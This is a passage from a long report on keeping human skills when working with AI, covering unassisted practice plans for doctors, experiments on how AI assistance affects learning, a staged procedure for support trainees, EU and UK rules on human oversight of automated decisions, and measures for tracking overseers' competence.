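| First look alone | Searching and judging on real cases | Immediate, from the AI's second look | None directly; judging first reduces over-reliance |
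| Simulator sessions | Rare cases, failures and wrong output | Complete, because the answers are known | Resuscitation trial; routine in aviation |

AI-off days are the remedy people suggest most often. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of routine work or simulation with the AI disabled. But the Polish doctors already did nearly half of their examinations without the software, and their detection rate still fell. The Japanese doctors also did many examinations without it, and their rate didn't fall. If the Polish decline was real, working without the AI isn't enough by itself to prevent it.

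AI-off days are better for practising teamwork than for practising how to find growths. One possible reason is that an ordinary examination gives doctors no feedback about what they missed. A growth that nobody notices isn't recorded, so a doctor can search carelessly for a whole AI-off day without realising it. Teamwork problems become apparent without anyone having to check for them.

When doctors take a first look without the AI, a second look with it can show them some of what they missed. Suppose a doctor finds 20 adenomas on first looks over several months, and the software's second look adds five more that the laboratory confirms. The doctor's first looks caught at most 80% of the adenomas, because the doctor and the software may both have missed others. If that figure drops to 65% a year later, the doctor has probably become less thorough, provided that the software and the mix of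 patients haven't changed much.

People may search less carefully when they know help is coming. Budzyń and colleagues cite a study of mammography in which doctors detected significantly less when they expected AI support. A hospital can guard against this by choosing at random which examinations get a second look with the software, and having the system reveal the choice only after the doctor completes the first look. Some patients then get no help from the software, so this approach suits hospitals that already do some examinations without it.

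Simulator sessions let people rehearse rare events, such as the software failing halfway through a difficult examination, and practise rejecting wrong marks. But people concentrate harder in a simulator, as they do in a test. If the problem is that their attention wanders during routine work, an hour in a simulator every few months may not help.

### A practice plan

A practice plan should cover the abilities that the organisation has decided to keep at full standard, except those that people still use in their daily work. A doctor who steers a colonoscope every week, for example, needs no extra practice at steering. The remaining abilities will mostly be taking over after a failure and doing the steps that the AI now does first, such as searching, noticing a gap or choosing a method.

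For a doctor who does 90 colonoscopies a year, the plan might look like this.

| Practice | How often | Feedback | Time per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First look alone on a real examination | 18 a year, chosen at random | Confirmed growths that the software adds | 1.5 hours |
| Recorded cases without the software | 7 cases a month | The correct answer after each case | 3 hours |
| Simulated failure or wrong marks | Twice a year | Discussion with a colleague who watched | 1 hour |

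This comes to about five and a half hours a year, assuming five extra minutes for each first look, about two minutes for each recorded case and half an hour for each simulation. The frequencies are starting points, and no trial has tested this combination. The recorded cases come in short monthly sessions because frequent practice did better in the resuscitation trial. They should include the small, flat or unusual growths that a doctor seldom meets. Choosing real examinations at random stops people from practising only on easy ones, though the doctor should be free to skip a patient for whom a longer examination would be risky. The simulated failures and the habit of having a colleague watch come from aviation.

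Practice is easier to arrange in office work, where no patient is under sedation. An analyst can record a rating for one contract in ten before opening the AI's version, which takes a few minutes and allows the two ratings to be compared. Given the accountants' case, an occasional rehearsal of the whole process also seems useful. Once a quarter, for example, a finance team could calculate one month's depreciation for one category of equipment without the software, then check the result against the system. If nobody remembers how to start, the team finds out while the system is still available to help.

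Feedback should cover how people reached an answer as well as whether it was right. The pilots in Casner's study had the most trouble knowing where they were and what came next, and a correct final answer can hide such trouble. A colleague can pause a recorded case and ask what the person expects to see next or what would change their mind.

The organisation can adjust the interval using its own AI-off tests. Suppose its retention margin is five points, and people who skip practice for six months lose eight points. If the loss is steady, they reach the margin after 3.75 months. People often lose more in the early months, so practising every three months would be safer, and practising monthly would allow for a missed session. If people who practise every three months still lose more than five points, more of the same practice may not help. It would be better to check first whether they get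 feedback on what they miss, and whether they still search for themselves when the AI is on.

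## Helping beginners without stopping them from learning

The main danger for trainees is never-skilling, which means failing to build the skills that experienced staff practise to keep. But an AI can also teach trainees by explaining unfamiliar ideas as they come up and commenting on every case they handle, which few supervisors have time to do. Experiments have found evidence that AI can both hinder and help learning.

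### Experiments in which people learned less

Grace Liu and colleagues ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States for *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In each, some people practised with an AI assistant and others alone, then everyone tried three more problems without help. The assistant already had the solutions, so a person could type "answer?" and copy the reply.

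In the first experiment, people who had practised fractions with AI solved 57% of the final problems, and those who had practised without it solved 74%. This gap is misleading because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. They meant to remove people who couldn't do basic fractions, but such people could still pass if they had AI, by copying its answers. This exclusion and an attention check left 120 of the 163 people without AI and 185 of the 191 with it.

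By a rough calculation, selective dropout could explain the whole gap. Suppose 26% of each group couldn't do fractions, the share that the researchers removed from the group without AI. About 44 such people would then remain in the AI group. If they solved none of the final problems and everyone else solved 74%, the AI group would average 56%, almost exactly what the researchers found.

Liu and colleagues recognised the problem and ran a second experiment with 667 people, using a short test before the practice to decide whom to exclude. They lost similar shares of both groups (12% and 13%). The AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the others 77%. This difference is about a third of that in the first experiment, but much harder to dismiss. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group scored 76% and the others 89%.

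In the second experiment, the loss was concentrated among people who said they had mainly used the AI to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints or clarification. But people chose how to use the AI, so the groups probably differed from the start. The 37 people who had the AI but said they didn't use it solved 89%, compared with 77% in the group that never had it. Ability or motivation probably explains that difference, since neither group used the AI. Either could also explain part of the gap between people who got answers and people who asked for hints.

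The participants were adults revisiting school arithmetic for about 15 minutes, with no extra reward for correct answers. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what happens to people's effort after they get easy help than of how they learn a new job.

A trial in Turkish high schools comes closer to ordinary learning. Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about 1,000 students to practise maths with an open chatbot, with a guided tutor built on the same model, or with no AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that the open chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but in an exam without AI those students scored 17% lower than students who had practised without it. The guided tutor gave hints designed by teachers and held back the solutions. It raised practice scores by 127% but did not significantly change exam scores, so practice scores alone would have been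 a misleading measure of learning.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied learning on the job. They gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. None had used Trio before, but most had been coding for at least seven years. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution.

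In a quiz immediately afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper gives a smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group was not significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people most need for checking an AI's work. Programmers without the assistant had run into more errors and fixed them themselves.

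Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group and sorted most of its members by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly asked it to find or fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the second task | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
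| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI, while the other 12 averaged about 33%. These groups are tiny, and keen learners may simply have asked better questions.

### Experiments in which people kept a gain

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that AI improved learning. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A random half could use ChatGPT or any similar tool. In a test without AI immediately afterwards, the students with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still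 3.9 points ahead, though this lasting gain is likely but not certain (p = .068).

Some of the gain on the first test came from cheating. Students who had used AI to study were more likely to break the rule against outside help, and excluding those who admitted it cuts the estimated gain from 0.28 standard deviations to 0.15. Nobody reported breaking the rule or was seen doing so a week later, so the later result is better evidence, even though it is smaller.

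The seven students who had the AI write for them handed in essays rated 1.5 standard deviations above those of the students without AI. When they wrote without it a week later, the advantage was gone. Students who had asked the AI to explain things still seemed to be ahead then. As in the other experiments, the students chose how to use the AI.

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,174 adults in Argentina. Participants read an email from a fictional boss, analysed several sources of information and wrote a reply that diagnosed a business problem. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant. Everyone then answered questions about the case without the assistant.

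With the assistant, people with less education improved their replies by 1.24 standard deviations and people with more education by 0.83. On the questions afterwards, the less educated group kept a gain of 0.17, and the more educated group had a smaller gain that could be due to chance. This is good evidence that the AI didn't prevent people from understanding the case they had just worked on, but weak evidence that they learned a new skill, because nobody had to solve a different case. Cruces and colleagues describe the questions as a check on where the gains came from, not a general test of skill.

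The closest study to real-time collaboration, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), followed 5,172 customer support staff as their company introduced software that reads customer chats as they happen and suggests replies. Staff could edit or ignore the suggestions. With the software, they solved 15% more problems per hour on average, and less skilled and less experienced staff solved about 30% more. Staff with two months' experience and the software did as well as staff with more than six months' experience without it.

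The software sometimes failed for a few minutes or hours, which let the researchers measure how quickly staff finished chats without it. After one month of using the software, staff were little faster during outages than they had been before it arrived, but after three months they were clearly faster. Only staff who had followed the suggestions closely from the start improved. Ordinary experience can't easily explain this, because staff who mostly ignored the suggestions also gained months of experience.

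The size of the gain is doubtful, though. Chats were 15% to 25% shorter during outages but only 10% to 15% shorter when the software was working. It is more likely that the chats during outages were different, perhaps with easier questions, than that staff worked faster without the AI. The researchers also could measure only how long those chats took, not whether staff solved the customer's problem.

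Patent lawyers are the only group here that researchers tested in a randomised trial after months of AI use. Autor (2025) registered the trial's design in *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*. Junior and senior lawyers either received training and a specialised AI tool for their daily work or carried on as before. They drafted parts of a patent and corrected two flawed drafts, then did similar tasks three months later. Experts who didn't know which lawyers had the tool scored the work. Some of the researchers worked for Google, which aimed to gain users for a product, according to the registration.

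*Does AI assistance enhance or erode expertise?* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports that having an AI tool improved the later unassisted work of senior lawyers but not that of juniors. The lack of improvement among juniors casts some doubt on the hope that trainees will learn a profession by watching an AI do it, but it doesn't show that the tool made their work worse.

Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other randomised studies that gave learners AI and then tested them without it. On average, learners who had used AI scored 0.19 standard deviations higher, with a plausible range from 0.08 to 0.29. This weakens the case for assuming that AI harms learning. But many studies of this kind use systems that researchers have adapted for teaching, so the average is a poor guide to how trainees would do with an ordinary chatbot.

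| Study | Randomised comparison | Result without AI | Time of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | AI or no AI during practice | 71% solved, against 77% | Immediately |
| Bastani and colleagues | Open chatbot, guided tutor or no AI | 17% lower after the chatbot, no significant harm after the tutor | After practice |
| Shen and Tamkin | AI or no AI during two tasks | 50%, against 67% | Immediately |
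| Contractor and Reyes | AI allowed or forbidden | 7.2 points higher, then 3.9 | Immediately and after a week |
| Cruces and colleagues | AI or no AI during one task | Slightly higher for less educated people | Immediately |
| Autor's trial | AI tool or usual methods | Better for seniors, not for juniors | After about three months |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | None, since the company introduced the software in stages | Shorter chats | During outages |

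### What may explain the different results

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* points out that experiments like these usually randomise who gets the AI but not how people use it. Most of the popular advice to ask AI for explanations instead of answers therefore rests on comparing people who chose to use it differently.

Contractor and Reyes found some better evidence in six experiments that randomly steered learners towards different uses of the same AI, for example with a tutor that withholds answers, written guidance or a requirement to take notes. In four of the six, learners steered towards doing more of the thinking scored higher afterwards. Three of those gains were modest, between 0.13 and 0.22 standard deviations, and one was 0.78. In one of the other two experiments, students given written guidance pasted in fewer questions but scored no higher on their exams. Hints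 and similar designs probably help, but a line of instructions from an employer is unlikely to make a large difference.

Beginners may also learn more if they make the first attempt alone. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study by Kumar and colleagues in which people learned more maths when they tried the problems before seeing an AI's explanation. But the two programmers with the highest average score in Shen and Tamkin's study got the code first and studied it afterwards. Two people are too few to prove much, but their scores are a reason to doubt that attempting first is the only way to learn.

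Bednar, Cleveland and colleagues at the University of Minnesota also tested the timing of AI use, in a randomised trial with about 100 law students (*Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, 2026). According to the blog Midwest Frontier AI, one group used AI from the outset and the other only as a final editor. This design can show whether timing matters, but not whether students would have learned more without AI.

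People's aims may matter as much as the AI's behaviour. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn and gave them a lottery ticket for every correct test answer. Cruces and colleagues paid people partly for their answers to questions asked afterwards. Both studies found gains. Shen and Tamkin told programmers to finish as fast as they could and paid them a flat fee, and Liu and colleagues didn't pay for correct answers either. Both of these studies found losses. The four studies differ in many other ways, so the pattern may have another cause. Still, an employer who judges trainees by speed creates conditions much like those in the experiments that found harm.

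Beginners may also learn less with AI because they spend less time studying. In the Middlebury experiment, students with and without AI studied for the same time, partly because they had little else to do in the laboratory. Outside a laboratory, people often use AI to finish sooner. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students by Strömberg and colleagues. In that study, the loss in exam scores was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest, and AI users who took as long as other students scored the same as them. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, which draws on millions of interactions on a commercial maths platform, also links AI to shorter study time and less learning. Neither comparison is randomised, but both are reasons to check what trainees do with the time they save.

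Feedback could explain why the support staff improved. When they tried a suggested reply, they saw how the customer responded and could use what worked in the next chat. Before they had the software, a manager reviewed a few of their chats each week and often just told them to be quicker. The programmers got less feedback with the AI. Code that fails to run is excellent feedback, and they missed much of it because the assistant supplied code that worked. An AI may therefore help people learn if it gives them more chances to find out what works, and hinder them if it fixes their mistakes before they notice them.

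The role of prior knowledge is less clear. The senior patent lawyers could presumably judge which of the AI's suggestions were good and why, while a junior may not be able to tell an elegant claim from a weak one. But in Argentina, the less educated people were the ones who clearly kept a gain, and the programmers learned less with AI at every level of coding experience. General experience doesn't seem to protect people from learning less. Knowing enough about the particular task to evaluate the AI's output might, although none of these studies tested that directly.

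If juniors don't learn, the harm may appear only when the seniors leave. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026), a commentary, warns that firms are hiring fewer juniors because AI now does the routine work that used to train them. This argument about never-skilling is plausible, but the experimental evidence for it is still short-term. A learning loss after half an hour of practice might grow over a two-year apprenticeship, or it might disappear once trainees find they can't manage alone.

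The delay before the test doesn't explain the conflict, because immediate tests found both losses and gains, and so did later tests. Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Barcaui (2025), in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework still did worse some time later. The delay does matter to employers, who need trainees to remember what they learned well after the training day. For example, the seven students who handed over their essays had an advantage that later disappeared, which an immediate check of their work would have missed.

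### A procedure for trainees

The following procedure combines the parts with the most evidence behind them, though no trial has tested the whole procedure. The example is a trainee in customer support whose AI agent reads each chat in real time and suggests replies. The procedure applies to the kinds of problem that the organisation wants trainees to be able to handle alone, and the agent can just answer the rest.

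The trainee types a likely cause of the customer's problem before the AI agent's suggestion appears. Thirty seconds is enough for a first guess, which adds ten minutes a day over 20 chats. If a delay could do harm, such as when someone is emptying the customer's account, the agent should give the answer at once and the trainee can work through the case later. A trainee who has never seen a type of problem should study a worked example before trying one.

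If the beginner's guess is wrong, the AI agent starts with a small hint. Suppose a customer can't open the payroll page. The first hint might be "What changed on this account this week?" and the second "Look at the new manager's permissions." After two hints, the agent gives the answer and explains it, since the customer is still waiting. The employer should write this rule into the agent's instructions, because developers' policies on dependence leave much to the model's judgment.

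After the chat, the trainee **explains the solution back** by writing two sentences on why it worked and when it would be the wrong one. A colleague or the agent compares them with an explanation an expert has already approved. The agent shouldn't grade them on its own judgment, because it may be too generous. None of the experiments above tested this step on its own, but it requires the kind of thinking the higher-scoring programmers did.

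The trainee should also question the agent. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers on the Minnesota study, argues that lawyers need the same skills to work with AI that they use against an opponent, such as asking about counterarguments. A support trainee can ask what else could cause the same fault, and what the customer would see if the suggested cause were wrong.

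**Beginners should get less help as their skill grows.** People who choose their own level of help tend to increase it. Four of Shen and Tamkin's programmers began by asking questions and ended by handing over the work, and the support staff followed more of the software's suggestions as the months passed. *Self-regulated AI use hinders long-term learning* (Poulidis and colleagues, 2025, cited by Contractor and Reyes) describes a 12-week chess course that compared an AI that gave tips only at key moments with one that students could also ask whenever they liked. As its title indicates, students learned less when they could decide when to get help. A supervisor should therefore set the level of help, using the record of first attempts.

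| Stage | What the trainee does alone | What the agent does | When to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Names a likely cause | Gives up to two hints, then the answer with reasons | 6 of the last 10 first attempts are right |
| Middle | Names the cause and drafts the reply | Gives one hint if the trainee asks, and checks the draft | 8 of the last 10 are right |
| Late | Handles the whole chat | Comments afterwards, and interrupts only to prevent harm | The trainee passes the unassisted check |

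These thresholds are starting points. If the cases get harder, a trainee's score can fall even while their skill is growing, so the supervisor should compare scores on similar cases before increasing the help again.

To pass an unassisted check, the trainee handles new cases with the agent off, at least a week after last getting help with that type of problem. Some cases should include a plausible but wrong reply for the trainee to correct, since the programmers who learned with AI were weakest at finding errors. Someone also has to supervise the check, because in two of Shen and Tamkin's early pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the people told not to use AI used it anyway.

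The check needs enough cases to tell skill from luck. Suppose the standard is 80%. With ten cases and a pass mark of eight, a trainee who is right only 60% of the time would pass about 17% of the time. With 20 cases and a pass mark of 16, that falls to 5%, while a trainee who is right 90% of the time would pass 96% of the time. A trainee exactly at the standard would still fail more than a third of the time, so it is fair to offer a second attempt with different cases. That raises the weaker trainee's overall chance of passing to about 10%. If a wrong answer could seriously hurt someone, the organisation should use more cases or a higher pass mark.

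A trainee who fails twice should go back to the middle stage for the types of case they got wrong and keep the late-stage arrangement for the rest. If their assisted results were excellent throughout, the supervisor should tell them so, because otherwise the failure will seem to have no explanation. In the Middlebury experiment, students who hadn't used AI expected it to add 25.5 points to their later test score, but the real gain was 3.9. Trainees may be just as wrong about how much they are learning.

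## What law and professional rules require

The EU's AI Act and its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) both rely on people to oversee automated decisions. Neither explicitly requires an employer to test what those people can do with the AI switched off, but the results of such tests could help an organisation show that its overseers are competent.

### Which systems the AI Act covers, and when

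The Act's rules on human oversight apply only to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. Others are high-risk because they are, or are part of, products that need an outside safety assessment. Colonoscopy software probably belongs to this second group. An agent that looks up facts in an ordinary business meeting is unlikely to be high-risk. But if an employer adapts a general-purpose agent to evaluate job candidates, the agent can become high-risk, and the employer can take on the developer's legal duties as well as its own.

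The oversight rules don't apply yet because the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), a law that amends the Act, postponed them. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

| Rule | Original start | Current position |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4, AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | Applies now, in a weaker form |
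| Articles 14 and 26, high-risk uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market or in use when the rules start are covered only if their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. So a private employer that starts using a recruitment tool in November 2027 might have no duties under Article 26 until the developer significantly changes the tool's design.

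For regulated products, the European Commission can also relax Article 14 where other EU product law gives equal protection. This power doesn't extend to Article 26, which covers the people who do the overseeing.

### What the Act asks of the people in charge

Article 14 mainly binds providers, the companies that develop AI systems. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires them to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, spot malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely.

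The provider must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias. The article stresses this for systems that supply information or recommendations for people's decisions, as an insight-surfacing agent does. Awareness is a low standard, because people can know about a bias and still act on it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the causes of the bias don't match the way the Act divides responsibility. For example, a developer can put a warning on the screen but can't control how many cases an employer gives each person in an hour.

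The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Both start from the system's proposed match, so even this rule doesn't require either person to show what they could do without the system.

Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and support those people. They must also monitor how the system operates and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The article does not require them to monitor the overseers' skill, and six months of logs would be too short to reveal a slow decline in it.

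Article 26 can nevertheless reasonably be read as creating a continuing duty. Overseers must *have* the necessary competence, so an employer whose staff had lost it would arguably be in breach even if they all held two-year-old certificates. And if only a doctor who is also searching will notice a growth that the software missed, the ability to search unaided is arguably part of that competence. No court has tested this reading, because the article doesn't apply yet.

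Article 4 covers every organisation that uses AI at work, including one with a simple meeting agent. Organisations used to have to take measures to ensure, as far as possible, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since July 2026 they have only had to take measures to support the development of that literacy, and they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The lawmakers explained that a stringent duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular.

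Even the old version would have done little to preserve professional skill, because AI literacy means understanding AI, including its opportunities and risks. A doctor could know a great deal about how detection software fails and still be poor at finding growths without it.

### What counts as meaningful human involvement

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. If a person is meaningfully involved, the decision isn't solely automated and the restriction doesn't apply. Organisations therefore have a strong reason to claim that a person makes the decisions.

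Under EU guidelines, human involvement must be more than a "token gesture", and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, adds that reviewers must be able to consider information that the algorithm didn't use. For example, an algorithm might flag an enormous payment as fraud when a person would quickly see that someone had misplaced a comma. If reviewers can't consider such information, the decision may still count as solely automated.

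The draft also describes a harder case, in which an interviewer thinks a candidate lacks leadership qualities but an algorithm has given the candidate 9 for leadership based on a cover letter. The interviewer may start to doubt their own judgment because it is harder to explain than a number. If they stop trusting it, the authority to overrule the score is of little use to them.

Courts have given only limited guidance. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The same year, an appeal court in Amsterdam found that human involvement in Uber's deactivation of some drivers' accounts was little more than symbolic.

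The UK has moved away from the EU's approach. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that on 5 February 2026, new Articles 22A to 22D replaced a general ban on solely automated decisions with a more permissive system of safeguards. UK law now defines such a decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement".

The UK regulator's draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), lists what human involvement requires ("ADM" means automated decision-making). The reviewer should assess the decision in time to change it, have the authority to do so, and consider the relevant data. They should also be "suitably trained and qualified" to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. The reviewer must be involved in every decision, so spot checks aren't enough, and the organisation should record how they were involved.

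Most real-time collaboration should pass these tests, because the person works on the case throughout. But passing them is weak evidence of whose judgment produced the result. The analysts in Anthropic's trial had the data, training and authority to disagree with the agent, yet they usually sided with it. An organisation whose staff were influenced that heavily could still pass every test.

The EU's version may change too, because a second omnibus, on data protection, is still going through the legislative process. The European Commission proposed changing Article 22, but the digital rights network EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early Council compromise appeared to drop the change. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council, which represents national governments, agreed its position in October 2026 and will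 now negotiate with the Parliament. Until a new law takes effect, the existing Article 22 applies.

### The gap between having competence and showing it

| Rule | What it asks for | Retesting over time | Proof without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Support for staff's understanding of AI | Not required | Not required |
| AI Act, Article 14 | A system that people can understand, override and stop | Not required | Not required |
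| AI Act, Article 26 | Overseers with competence, training, authority and support | Not required | Not required |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Meaningful involvement, as regulators interpret it | Not in the article | Not in the article |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A | Meaningful involvement | Not in the article | Not in the article |

Regulators' guidance sometimes goes further than the laws. The ICO, for example, recommends testing reviewers with planted errors, but these tests are done with the AI on, so they don't test whether reviewers can do the task without it. The Dutch draft has sections on competence, training, and testing and monitoring. The authority published its final guidance in July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. An organisation that makes significant decisions about people in the Netherlands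 should read that guidance before designing its own tests.

Guidance isn't law, but ignoring it can make a breach harder to defend. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) is still a draft. It states that the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which should carry more weight.

### Duties on particular professions

Professional rules can bind people more tightly than general AI law. The clearest example is in aviation, where US airline pilots must by law have made a minimum number of recent take-offs and landings. Regulators also advise pilots to practise manual flying, but that advice is mostly not binding. The legal minimum only counts recent practice, and separate checks assess how well pilots fly.

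Doctors in the UK have a binding duty to be competent in all aspects of their work. To keep their licence, they must also revalidate, normally every five years, based on regular appraisals. Revalidation checks doctors over time, but it relies on evidence from their whole practice and includes no standard test of unassisted skill. If a doctor always uses detection software, good results could reflect the software's ability as much as the doctor's.

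The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies lawyers' existing duty of competence to generative AI. Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what their tools can and can't do, and they remain responsible for checking the output. The opinion is advisory, but each state's conduct rules are binding. A lawyer who can no longer draft a contract alone hasn't necessarily broken these rules, as long as they can still check an AI's draft properly.

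Researchers' proposals are not binding, including the recommendation in the colonoscopy debate for regular work with the AI turned off. A hospital or law firm can make them binding on its staff through employment contracts or internal policy. It should first check the current rules of its regulator, insurer and professional body, because these differ between countries and specialties.

### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

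In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can make a faulty system look acceptable without making it any better. Green surveyed 41 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests that people mostly can't. An agency can then adopt a faulty system, point to the human reviewer as a safeguard, and blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

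Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan, and the agency would need democratic approval before going ahead.

Defenders of the AI Act reply, with good reason, that it doesn't let human oversight replace a sound system. Providers of high-risk systems must also meet requirements on risk management, data and accuracy, and Article 14 directs oversight particularly at risks that persist despite those requirements. People can also catch some errors without rare skill, such as the misplaced comma, and the experiments on cognitive forcing show that better design can reduce over-reliance. These points rebut the claim that human oversight must be useless, but they don't show that it works in a particular workplace.

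Later evidence from recruitment mostly supports Green. In *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on employers' use of automated hiring tools, the regulator, the ICO, found that most employers believed their tools only supported decisions, but the evidence indicated that the tools were making some of them. In one case study, a manager had been trained to review every candidate's score but gave those marked red only a glance before rejecting them. The people whom the system might have wrongly rejected didn't get the proper human review that successful candidates got.

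The employers cited the manager's presence to argue that the restrictions on automated decisions didn't apply, much as Green predicted. The ICO disagreed and classed such rejections of candidates as solely automated. It told employers to provide meaningful human involvement for every candidate or apply the legal safeguards for automated decisions. So although an oversight rule can legitimise token human review, a regulator can also use it to expose that practice by looking at what people actually do. The ICO doesn't report how many employers it examined or what share of decisions were affected, so its findings can't show how common the problem is.

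### Should the law require proof of competence?

*The oversight paradox*, a July 2026 article published by the World Economic Forum, proposes that oversight rules require "a demonstrated ability to override the system" and that organisations provide structured practice without the system. Like Bainbridge, the author reasons that automation takes away the practice that keeps overseers competent. The Forum notes that the views are the author's own.

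The argument is plausible, but much of its evidence concerns how fast AI is improving rather than any loss of human skill. One of its comparisons counts against the remedy. In the article, human experts score about 65% on a test of doctoral-level science questions, and the leading model scores about 94%. If their errors are independent, the model alone would be right on 32.9% of questions (0.94 × 0.35) and the expert alone on 3.9% (0.06 × 0.65). When only one of them is right, it would be the model about nine times in ten. An expert who had kept all their skill but overruled the model at every disagreement would therefore make the results much worse.

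Any test should therefore measure whether people override the AI in the right cases, not only whether they can press the stop button or reach an answer alone.

The better argument for a legal duty is about incentives. Patients and job applicants bear much of the harm from poor oversight, and they can't see whether the overseer is competent. Employers also have reason to train too little, because trained staff can leave for a competitor, as in the model by Singh and colleagues. A requirement that applied to all employers would reduce the advantage of neglecting their staff's skills.

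If the law relies on a person to catch errors, it seems reasonable to ask for evidence that they can. This applies whether their skill has declined or they never had it, so the case doesn't depend on whether AI erodes skill, on which the colonoscopy evidence is mixed.

Cost is a serious objection, though. An employer with 200 overseers would spend nearly 550 hours on each round of even an 82-case test, which can detect only large losses in one person, plus the time to prepare new cases. EU lawmakers have just weakened a much lighter duty on AI literacy because of its burden on smaller companies, so a general testing requirement looks politically unlikely.

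Employers could also game the test by choosing easy cases, coaching people for them or taking weak performers off the list of overseers beforehand. Even people who pass honestly may not use the skill at work. The hiring manager in the ICO's case study might have judged the red candidates well in an exam. Green's warning also applies, because a certificate of competence could become another reason to trust a faulty system.

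Finally, if the law named particular tasks, staff might have to keep practising them for years after a better check had made those skills unnecessary. Legislators are usually slower to remove a requirement than companies are to change their software.

A narrow duty would avoid most of these drawbacks. It could apply only where a mistake may cause serious harm and a person either has to take over before help arrives or is the main check on the AI. The organisation would list the abilities the duty covers, explain its choice and revise the list when the system changes. It would then have to produce recent evidence from unassisted cases and planted errors, counting bad overrides as well as missed errors. To make the evidence harder to game, an outside body could supply some of the cases, and the results could cover everyone who oversaw the system during the year, even those who had since moved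 to other work.

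## Tracking the results and acting on them

Staff, cases and the AI change, so one good test result soon goes out of date. To show that its overseers are still competent, an employer needs a record that continues from year to year and covers their work with and without the AI.

### Four groups of measures

| Group | What to record | Who collects it | How often | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
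| Joint results | Accuracy, time and serious errors with the AI on | Whoever already checks finished work | Monthly | They can rise while people lose skill |
| Unassisted performance | Accuracy and time on an AI-off test | Someone outside the team's management | Twice a year | Easier cases, familiarity with the test or missing people can hide a fall |
| Reliance | Correct advice adopted and correct disagreements kept | A data specialist, from the agent's log and a sample of first answers | Every three months | The AI's errors are rare, so the counts are small |
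| Resilience | Recovery in outages and knowledge kept after staff leave | The operations manager | After each outage or departure, plus one planned exercise a year | Postponed work can look like coping |

No study has tested these intervals, and a team that handles few cases may need longer ones.

Singh and colleagues distinguish how good an AI's output is when the AI works from how often it works. The joint results should list the two separately, because an update to the AI can improve one and worsen the other. They should also include the date of each update, because a jump in accuracy the week after one probably doesn't mean the staff have improved.

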